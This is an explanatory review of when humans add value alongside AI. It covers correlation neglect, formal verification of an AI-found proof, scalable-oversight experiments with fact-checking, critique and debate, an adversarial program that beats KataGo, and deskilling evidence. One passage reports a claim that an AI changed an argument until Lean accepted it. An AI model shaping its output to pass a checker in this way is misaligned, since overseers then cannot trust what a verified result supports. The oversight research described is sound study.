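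Some clues are in both sets. If the person has already seen five of the AI's 20 clues, the information overlap is 25%.

Someone who knew exactly how the two estimates overlapped would count each clue once. They could never do worse than the AI alone, because at worst they would have nothing to add, and they could do much better. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. If both relied on the same X-ray, the second flag would raise that chance much less.

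People often treat shared evidence as independent, a mistake called *correlation neglect*. For example, an assessor reads a garage's invoice and suspects that the claim is inflated. The AI flags the claim too, based on the same invoice. The assessor takes this as confirmation and becomes more confident, although both judgments rest on the same invoice. Amin and colleagues cite experiments on how people form beliefs, and a study of radiologists, as evidence that people make this mistake.

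The person in the model always makes this mistake. They know how precise the AI is, but they combine its estimate with their own as if the two had no clues in common, so the shared clues count twice. Let h be the precision of the person's information, m the precision of the AI's, and p the precision of what anyone would guess before seeing a clue. Let λ be the overlap, and let T = p + h + m. The average squared errors are:

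- person alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + m)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λm/T²

The first part of the last line is the error the person would make if the two sets of clues were separate. The second part is a penalty for overlap, which grows with the share of the AI's clues that the person already had.

The results depend on the amount of overlap. The table gives examples for a person whose own information is as precise as the starting guess (h = p), and it expresses the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

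| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | never | up to 2.6 | above 2.6 |
| Middling (60%) | up to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| High (85%) | up to 1 | never | above 1 |

When overlap is below one half, most of what the AI contributes is new, so even a weak AI helps, and complementarity lasts until the AI is well ahead of the person. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm because the person double-counts evidence they already had and gets little new evidence. The AI becomes useful only once it is stronger, and the period of complementarity is short. With overlap above 75%, complementarity never occurs, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

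The AI alone eventually outperforms the combination at every level of overlap in the table. When a strong AI doubles its precision, the benefit of adding the person's clues falls to about a quarter of what it was, but the penalty for double counting falls only to about half, so the penalty eventually exceeds the benefit. The same happens in the override formula, because the AI makes fewer errors for the reviewer to correct while the reviewer still wrongly overrides the same share of its right answers.

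### What makes automation inevitable in the model

Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable as AI improves, provided that people's use of it does not. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The person always neglects correlation and never learns to stop. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never lose to the AI alone.
- There is some overlap. With none, treating the two estimates as independent is correct, and the person always adds something.
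- Overlap stays about the same as the AI improves. The paper justifies this by having the AI draw new clues at random from a fixed pool of accessible data, so that it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in steady proportions.
- The person's own information doesn't grow.
- The person always blends the two estimates and can't simply adopt the AI's.
- The AI can reach enough data to cross the threshold.

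The last assumption is that the AI in the model can use only the clues it can access, which may not include all of the person's. The model's formulas then imply that if the AI can never access more than half of the person's clues, the AI alone never overtakes the person with AI, no matter how much other data it has. In that case, the person remains worth including even if they keep double counting.

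Low overlap between what a person and an AI know does not always mean the person can contribute. Suppose the person has ten clues and the AI has 100, including all ten. The overlap is only 10%, but the person has nothing to add. Whether people stay useful depends more on how much of their knowledge the AI lacks than on how much of the AI's knowledge is new to them.

The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time. In the best case for the person, their information doesn't overlap with the AI's. Even then, if the AI's information is ten times as precise as the person's, and the person's is as precise as the starting guess, including the person reduces the average squared error by about 8%. If the AI's is 100 times as precise, the reduction is about 1%. The AI alone is never more accurate than the two together in this model, but an employer might still choose it to avoid paying for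 the person's time.

### Information that only the person has

The most direct way to escape the model's conclusion is for people to have information the AI lacks. Hemmer and colleagues tested this with house prices. They trained an AI on each house's address, size and number of rooms, then asked people to estimate prices with its help. One group also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI never received. The researchers report that this extra information produced complementarity.

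The photograph was private only because the researchers withheld it from the AI. An AI that can read images could use it too, and the person's advantage would vanish without the AI reasoning any better. Amin and colleagues accept that overlap can change if new sensors or types of data give the AI more information. This is already happening in medicine, where AMIE now questions patients itself instead of reading a doctor's summary.

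The human advantage will probably last longest where nobody records the information, or where people have a reason to keep it from a machine. A claimant may tell an assessor in confidence about a divorce that explains an odd date. A nurse may notice that a patient is more frightened than yesterday. But people can often give the AI such facts without overriding it. They need a say in the answer only if the information is hard to put into words or the AI handles it badly.

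### Errors of different kinds

A person who has no information the AI lacks can still help by making different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. Zöller and colleagues found the same pattern with doctors. But a second AI costs far less than three human raters, so it could be the better one to buy even though its errors are more similar to the first AI's.

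Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when someone who doesn't know how good an AI is can still be certain of gaining from its predictions. In their model, this is possible if the predictions are known to have at least some link to the truth and the AI tends to guess too high when the person guesses too low, and vice versa. If both tend to err in the same direction, the person can be certain of gaining only if the AI is good enough, or their own judgement poor enough, to make up for it.

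They then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors had a correlation of 0.96, so people and the AI were nearly always wrong in the same direction. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They also tried several prompts that told the AI to reason differently, such as by taking a contrarian view. Only one combination of prompt and dataset made the correlation negative, and the improvement in the combined forecast was small. When errors are as similar as they were on ForecastBench, a person can add little to the AI's forecast either.

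People can reason differently about the same information, so wider access to data doesn't directly remove this source of complementarity. But it helps only if the AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't and someone recognises them. In the simulated chess teams, the weaker partner still had some better moves after the managers could no longer identify them.

Xu and colleagues found one reason why it is hard to identify the questions that people can answer and the AI can't. The AI's average confidence was 0.65 on questions that only people got right, compared with 0.77 or more on questions it got right, and that gap should help. But its confidence was lowest, at 0.52, on questions that both people and the AI got wrong. An organisation that sends people the AI's least certain answers will therefore send them many questions that they can't answer either.

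### Learning to use the AI

If people become a burden because they misuse AI, using it better should delay automation, and people can change how they use it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 participants in which a redesigned incentive significantly reduced overreliance on AI. According to the paper, though, badly designed incentives can make decisions worse. Berger and colleagues' comparison of past experiments suggests that feedback may also help.

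Learning when the AI is likely to be wrong gets harder as it improves. A person who reviews 100 answers from a 99% accurate AI, with perfect feedback on each, will see about one mistake. One mistake is too few to show what the AI's mistakes have in common, and a new model may replace the AI before the person has seen ten. People may also be misled by their experience with other people. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tests the hypothesis that people judge an AI by the features of a task that matter for human performance. Someone who does this will expect an AI that solves hard problems to get easy ones right, and may not check its answers to the easy ones.

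Designers can make the learning easier. Amin and colleagues suggest building interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's advice from what the person already knows, and training AI to predict what people miss. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative argues that an AI with predictable weak spots is easier to oversee than one that fails rarely and at random.

These measures would help most where the person still has a lot to add. They also depend on the AI or its designer having information about what the person knows. An AI with that information can itself account for the overlap between its knowledge and the person's, and prompt the person only for what is missing. The combined result may then be excellent even if the person has learned nothing about the AI.

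### Goals that change or exist only in people's heads

The override formula and the overlap model both assume that a right answer exists and that the person and the AI are looking for the same one, but at work the goal can change. After a flood, an insurer's managers might decide in a meeting to pay small claims without the usual evidence. An AI that follows last month's rules will refuse claims the company wants to pay, and an assessor who was at the meeting will be right to override it. These overrides would count as spoiled answers by the old standard.

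This advantage lasts until someone tells the AI about the decision. An AI with access to the company's messages and meeting notes might learn of it before the assessor does. Knowledge of existing goals is therefore a kind of private information, and like other private information, it gives the human less of an advantage as the AI gains context.

Unwritten know-how may remain a human contribution for longer, partly because workers have a reason to protect it. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model AI that copies a worker's style or way of doing a task. Such a twin can help the worker produce better work more efficiently, but as it improves it could replace them. Workers in the model choose how much to invest in training their twin. A worker who expects to be replaced has a reason to invest less, so some knowledge may stay unshared even when an AI could learn it.

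More data is less useful when the person hasn't yet decided what they want. A claimant torn between a repair and a cash payment may not know which they want until someone asks. An AI can predict the choice, perhaps better than the claimant could have a week earlier, but if the claimant chooses the other option, the prediction is wrong by definition. The override formula doesn't apply here, because there is no right answer to override until the claimant has chosen.

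## Can people find the mistakes of an AI more capable than they are?

The override formula takes a reviewer's correction rate as given. When the AI is much more capable than the reviewer, that rate depends on whether the reviewer can recognise mistakes in work they couldn't have produced.

Sometimes they can, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly work out which two prime numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Plans for human oversight of advanced AI rely on this asymmetry.

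Checking an AI's work can take as much effort as doing it. An insurance assessor can easily check whether an AI added up a repair bill correctly, but to check whether it was right to call a fire accidental, the assessor may have to investigate the fire again. Omissions are even harder to find, because nothing in the AI's answer points to the diagnosis or the exclusion clause it failed to consider.

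### A proof that nobody could read

The asymmetry is greatest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, with no paper in English. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

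Mathematicians were nevertheless certain within a day that the proof was correct. In Lean, every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules, and a program called a kernel checks each one. The check doesn't require understanding why the proof works, and it is equally strict for every line.

People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

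A kernel can have bugs, and Lean's had one in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers guarded against this. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. They then ran that proof through several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The raw proof was an inert file, so malicious code hidden in the original code couldn't interfere with the checks.

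Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations. Rubinstein used Anthropic's own coding agent to run the checks, but published the scripts so anyone can repeat them.

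### What was left for people to judge

A kernel can check a proof in Lean, but it can't check whether the statement being proved means what mathematicians think it means. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, give this as the reason to learn to read Lean even if an AI writes it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but is false. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this at once.

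For the Riemann hypothesis, this part was easy. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Volunteers put it in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People therefore had to trust a short statement and the library definitions it uses, rather than 17 million lines of code.

The statement isn't always short. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the strongest evidence for them to be that Axiom's system could prove the theorem. This is reasonable evidence, since most mistakes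 in the definitions would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof can't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier.

People can also misunderstand what has been checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it proved more.

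Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that a valid Lean proof may give no support to the written proof it came from, because an AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this result concerns the hardest possible cases, so little follows from it about ordinary papers. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a written explanation, but a valid Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the Lean statement is right.

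Understanding the proof takes further work. On 25 November, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. By then, Rubinstein's guide to the original argument, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages. The guide reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but did not fully prove any of them.

Machine checking can replace human checking where people can write down exactly what counts as a correct answer. Nobody has written down exactly what counts as a fair ruling on an insurance claim or a sensible treatment plan.

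### Dividing fact-checking between people and AI

Where no kernel exists, people can use AI to help them judge AI. This approach, called *amplified oversight* or *scalable oversight*, aims to let people assess work they couldn't assess unaided. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on a task where the AI was already better than the people.

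The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from realistic conversations, and especially careful human raters had already labelled them. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

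The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers selected them for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote and 87.7% for the AI.

The researchers then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human vote otherwise. People decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. This division of work achieved complementarity without anyone having to decide whether to override the AI.

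The gain was larger than the 0.4 points that Xu and colleagues got from a similar idea. Jain and colleagues say the gain arose because the AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI. But the researchers picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it might be smaller on new sentences.

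This method can find only the mistakes the AI makes when it is unsure. Based on the published percentages, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences that no person looked at because the AI's confidence was above the cut-off. Sending every sentence above the cut-off to people wouldn't have helped overall, because the AI was more accurate than people on those sentences.

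#### Which kind of help worked

In the second wave, the researchers gave raters different parts of the AI's work. Nine groups each got a different form of help and a tenth got none, with about 72 people in each group. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
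| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

Only the search results and quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right but misled people when they were wrong, which was about 40% of the time on these sentences. Quotations helped without pushing raters towards a conclusion. They also kept checking easier than producing, since a rater can read a quotation from a web page much faster than find it.

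The researchers then offered this form of help to all their raters, so that each sentence would get enough votes for a majority. With this help, the raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%, two percentage points above the result with unaided raters. But the unaided votes came from the first wave, and many raters had practised since. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

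#### The third wave

A third wave, with about 471 people in each of four groups, suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided individual raters now got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1%. Giving people the sentences that the AI was unsure about still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%. But on those sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who were shown everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, did significantly worse than raters who had no help.

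Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target, because help that suits a beginner can hold back someone more skilled. Learning may not explain all of the change, since people who were good at the task may have been more likely to return. Either way, an organisation that tested its AI assistant only once, on new reviewers, could keep using it long after it had started doing harm.

People still helped in all these tests, but only because the researchers limited their contribution to one sentence in seven. When people rated every sentence with AI help, they were more accurate than without it but less accurate than the AI alone. The study also needed careful human raters to supply the right answers. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and without them nobody could measure whether people were still helping.

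### Critiques and debates

An AI can also look for flaws in another AI's work and show them to a person. OpenAI tested this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. It found more bugs than individual human reviewers did. Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT didn't find more bugs than it found alone, but they did report fewer bugs that didn't exist. It is easier to dismiss a false alarm about a particular line than to find a bug in a whole program.

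In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them. A false claim should be easier to reject when a capable opponent points out what is wrong with it. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

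That is a large gain, but the judges could have understood the story if they had been able to read it. The debaters could also quote passages that a program had confirmed were in the text, so judges had some evidence they could trust. In two earlier studies where judges had the same text as the debaters but little time to read it, debate didn't help. Jain and colleagues conclude from results like these that debate helps only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't.

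Their own debate condition was a weak test because the AI had no training in arguing for both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest form of help. The raters may have ignored that text. Together, these experiments support giving people specific pieces of evidence to check, but they are much weaker evidence that people can judge an argument beyond their understanding.

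### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

An AI that is far better than people on average can still make mistakes that people easily recognise. In 2022, for example, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Amateurs could beat this program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

The adversarial program had found a type of position that KataGo misjudged badly. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and good players rarely reach such positions, so the weakness barely affected its average results. Once the program had found the strategy, people could understand it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

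In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some stopped the original attack, but when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the attackers won most of their games, usually with variations on the same strategy.

People had studied superhuman Go programs for years without noticing this weakness. A second program found it by searching for positions where KataGo failed, and people could then see what was wrong. This is a better model for amplified oversight than asking people to review ordinary output, because the search finds failures that people can't find themselves.

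The example also shows why average accuracy can mislead when someone has a reason to look for weaknesses. An insurer's AI might rule correctly on 99% of last year's claims. If a fraudster discovers one kind of false claim that the AI always approves, next year's claims will include many more of that kind.

### Attention fades when a machine is watching

Reviewers must also keep looking for mistakes, and people lose attention over time, in addition to missing more targets when targets are rare. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional jumps of twice the usual length. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

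People may search less when an AI is also looking. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite two small experiments. In one, doctors moved their eyes less when an AI was marking possible growths on a video of the bowel. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. An AI for colonoscopy can mark only what the camera shows, so a doctor who looks around less may also give the AI less to examine.

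### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of *deskilling* comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics began using an AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others. Looking only at colonoscopies done without AI, the researchers compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic, while doctors were getting used to the AI.

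The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. That share fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

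The main objection is that other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each procedure.

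In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou points out that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths, and that detection started low compared with the US target of 35%. Detection fell most at the two clinics where it had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could partly be unusually high chance results returning to normal.

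The fall also didn't extend to the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and they found cancer in eight patients after the AI's introduction, compared with six before. Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change in effort or habit seems more likely, and would be easier to reverse.

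The closest thing to a replication found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a hospital in Yokohama for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked in both kinds. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved over time, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

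This study was much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single hospital, and its doctors regularly did some of their work without AI throughout, which may have preserved their skill. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so nobody knows whether its doctors would have improved more without it.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that in the same data doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers when working without AI. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers found without AI and 16 with it. They added that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to have missed them, and that the two groups of patients probably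 differed in some unrecorded way. That is plausible, but such a difference could also have affected the study's main result.

The evidence of deskilling in medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Doctors are more convinced than the data justify. In a US survey described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

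### When the baseline falls

The Polish figures may be an example of what Heydari calls a measurement trap, in which AI looks more useful because people have become worse without it. After the clinics introduced the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with it and 22.4% without it, so it seemed to add about three points. Before that, the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures on their own. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the benefit of AI in many earlier colonoscopy trials may partly reflect a similar fall in detection among doctors in the unaided group.

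A fair test therefore needs doctors who haven't been using the AI. A US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies came closer to this by comparing 42 Veterans Health Administration facilities that had received AI devices with 97 control facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. A decline among doctors who had been using the AI is less likely to explain that gain.

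Heydari points out that switching the AI off for a day measures what people can do now, not what they could have done if they had never used it. Heydari also describes an experiment with students that allowed this comparison. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it, but later did worse without it than students who had never had it. A version of the same model that gave guidance designed with teachers largely avoided this harm. These students were still learning, so the result applies more directly to trainees than to experienced doctors. It still matters for oversight, because the people who will review AI in twenty years are learning their jobs with AI now.

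## Is augmentation a lasting arrangement or a step towards automation?

Most experiments so far have tested one task at a time, such as diagnosing a written case or checking a sentence. A job consists of many tasks, and AI can take over some of them completely while the worker gets more done. AI has automated those tasks but augmented the job, so two people looking at the same workplace can disagree about whether they are seeing automation or augmentation.

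### Jobs made of tasks

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* sorts a nurse's work into tasks that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates, or newly creates. The insurance assessor's work can be sorted the same way. Suppose each claim takes two hours, split evenly among reading documents, working out the payment, writing letters, and interviewing the claimant before ruling. AI then takes over one task after another and does each without help.

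| Tasks AI has taken over | Assessor's time per claim | Claims in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 20 |
| Documents | 1.5 hours | 27 |
| Documents and payments | 1 hour | 40 |
| Documents, payments and letters | 30 minutes | 80 |
| All four | none | no assessor needed |

If the assessor still does a share s of the original work, and the rest takes no human time, the assessor's output is 1/s times what it was. Output per assessor therefore rises each time AI takes over a task, and is highest just before AI takes the last one. Rising output per worker is weak evidence that augmentation will last, because output would also rise on the way to full automation.

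Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presents the need for people as either a bottleneck on AI's benefits or a "force multiplier" that keeps everyone employed. In this example it is both. The half-hour interview limits how many claims the insurer can settle, which makes the assessor's time so valuable. How many assessors keep their jobs depends on demand. If claims stay at 2,000 a week, the insurer needs 100 assessors at the start but only 25 once they have just the interviews and rulings left to do.

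*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists several reasons the boundary between human and AI tasks moves. Companies may automate work because AI has become cheap enough or capable enough, or because the work is dangerous for people. They may also take work back from AI after quality or customer service suffers.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) summarises economists' task models, in which automation takes existing tasks away from people while innovation creates new ones that people do better than machines. Augmentation lasts if innovation creates these tasks at least as fast as automation removes the old ones.

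### The three stages

*Cyborg Periods*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes three successive periods in which people outperform AI, then human-AI teams outperform either alone, then AI outperforms people. In 2023 they placed AI alignment research and high-level decisions in organisations in the first period. They placed programming, visual art and trading arguably in the second, and chess, Go and shogi in the third.

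Their budget test defines these periods by how best to divide $1,000 between people and AI. In the first period, all of it should go to people, and in the third, all to AI. In the middle period, the best division includes both, and would still include both if the price of either changed tenfold. The division can be very uneven. A project that spends $950 on computing and $50 on a person is in the middle period if the person would still be worth hiring at ten times the price.

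A reader of the post doubted the chess example, having seen a discussion suggesting that human-computer teams still beat engines. The reader also argued that the person can always defer to the engine. One reply was that buying more hardware could probably provide the same benefit, and that $1 million of computing would help a team more than its top human player. The reader still wanted clear evidence that the human contribution to chess had become negligible. That evidence is hard to find because almost every tournament game is now a draw.

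The two sides were partly discussing different claims. One is that a person adds nothing to an engine, and the other is that what the person adds is worth less than it costs. The budget test depends only on the second claim, which is easier to establish and matters more to an employer.

The stages also fit tasks better than jobs. A programmer's work in 2023 included writing routine code, where AI already helped, and deciding what to build, where it helped much less. Even if every existing task reaches the third stage, the job survives as long as it keeps gaining new tasks that are still in the first or second. The stage account doesn't explain where new tasks would come from or why they would run out.

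### What usage logs show

The *Anthropic Economic Index* is the longest public record of how people divide work with an AI. In this series of reports, Anthropic uses its model Claude to classify samples of Claude's conversations. Anthropic describes augmentation as collaborating with Claude and automation as delegating to it.

In the Index, automation covers two patterns. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document. In a *feedback loop*, the user also sends back corrections or error messages. Augmentation covers learning about a subject, working with Claude on something, and asking Claude to check the user's own work. This differs from augmentation as used so far, because the Index records how people use Claude, whether or not it helps them.

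| Edition | Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | Programming interface: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | winter 2024–25 | 43% | 57% | – |
| March 2025 | early 2025 | 43% | 57% | – |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | 52% | – |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | – | up slightly | down slightly |
| June 2026 | spring 2026 | no overall split | no overall split | no overall split |

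The last column covers the programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests to Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic found that businesses used the API mainly for automation. Automation's share of chat use rose earlier in 2025 but had fallen by November, the month covered by the January edition from Anthropic (2026). In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported slightly more augmentation in both chat and the API.

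These shares depend heavily on how researchers classify the feedback loops. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) used Index data on 3,364 combinations of task and interaction pattern and reported 78.7% augmentation, which it took as evidence against the idea that AI kills jobs. But it counted feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. Anthropic counts them as automation, and by that definition the same data give 46.2% augmentation and 53.8% automation.

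#### How both shares can move without anyone changing

The small rise in augmentation may reflect coding's move from chat to the API rather than any change in behaviour. The Decoder reports that this move was under way and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up a growing share of API use.

Automation's share of conversations can fall in both chat and the API even when people delegate as much as before. Suppose each has 100 conversations. In chat, 28 of the 40 coding conversations and 21 of the 60 others are automation, which is 49% of the total. In the API, 77% are automation. If half of the coding conversations move from chat to the API and nothing else changes, automation falls from 49% to 44% in chat and from 77% to 76% in the API, but stays at 63% overall. Both shares fall because coding is more automated than the rest of chat but less automated than the API's original conversations.

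The published shares don't show how much of the change came about this way. A trend would be more convincing if it held for the same users doing the same tasks.

Anthropic (2026) made a better comparison in the June edition, rating how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they produced the same kind of output. For example, conversations that produced a blog post had a median of 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but sessions that did so in Claude Code had a median of one human prompt. Claude Code users also tended to have stronger models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations with Sonnet.

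This suggests that a product's design affects how people share work with AI, though people who want to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code. As use shifts to agents, delegation could grow even if the split within each product stayed the same.

The June edition also has evidence for augmentation. In work conversations linked to the highest-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those linked to the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic suggests that people stay involved in the most valuable work, but users may also have needed more turns because Claude's first answers to harder questions were worse.

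Usage logs can't show whether augmentation will last. They don't record whether anyone checks the output, and a company may review every answer that comes through the API while the result of a long chat may go unread. The split between augmentation and automation also counts each conversation once, whether it is a one-line translation or a day of work by an agent. Nor do logs record how well the person or the AI performs alone, so they can't show whether the company would do better to keep the person or the AI.

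### Software development

Programmers have gone through three ways of working with AI in about five years. They first used assistants, which suggest the next few lines while a developer types. They then began using agents, which take a description of a change, edit the files, run the tests and return the result for a person to check. By 2026, some developers were running several agents at once and using other agents to manage them.

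#### Trials with developers

AI coding assistants clearly augmented developers, at least as measured by tasks completed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, pooled field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise, and less experienced developers gained more.

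In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster.

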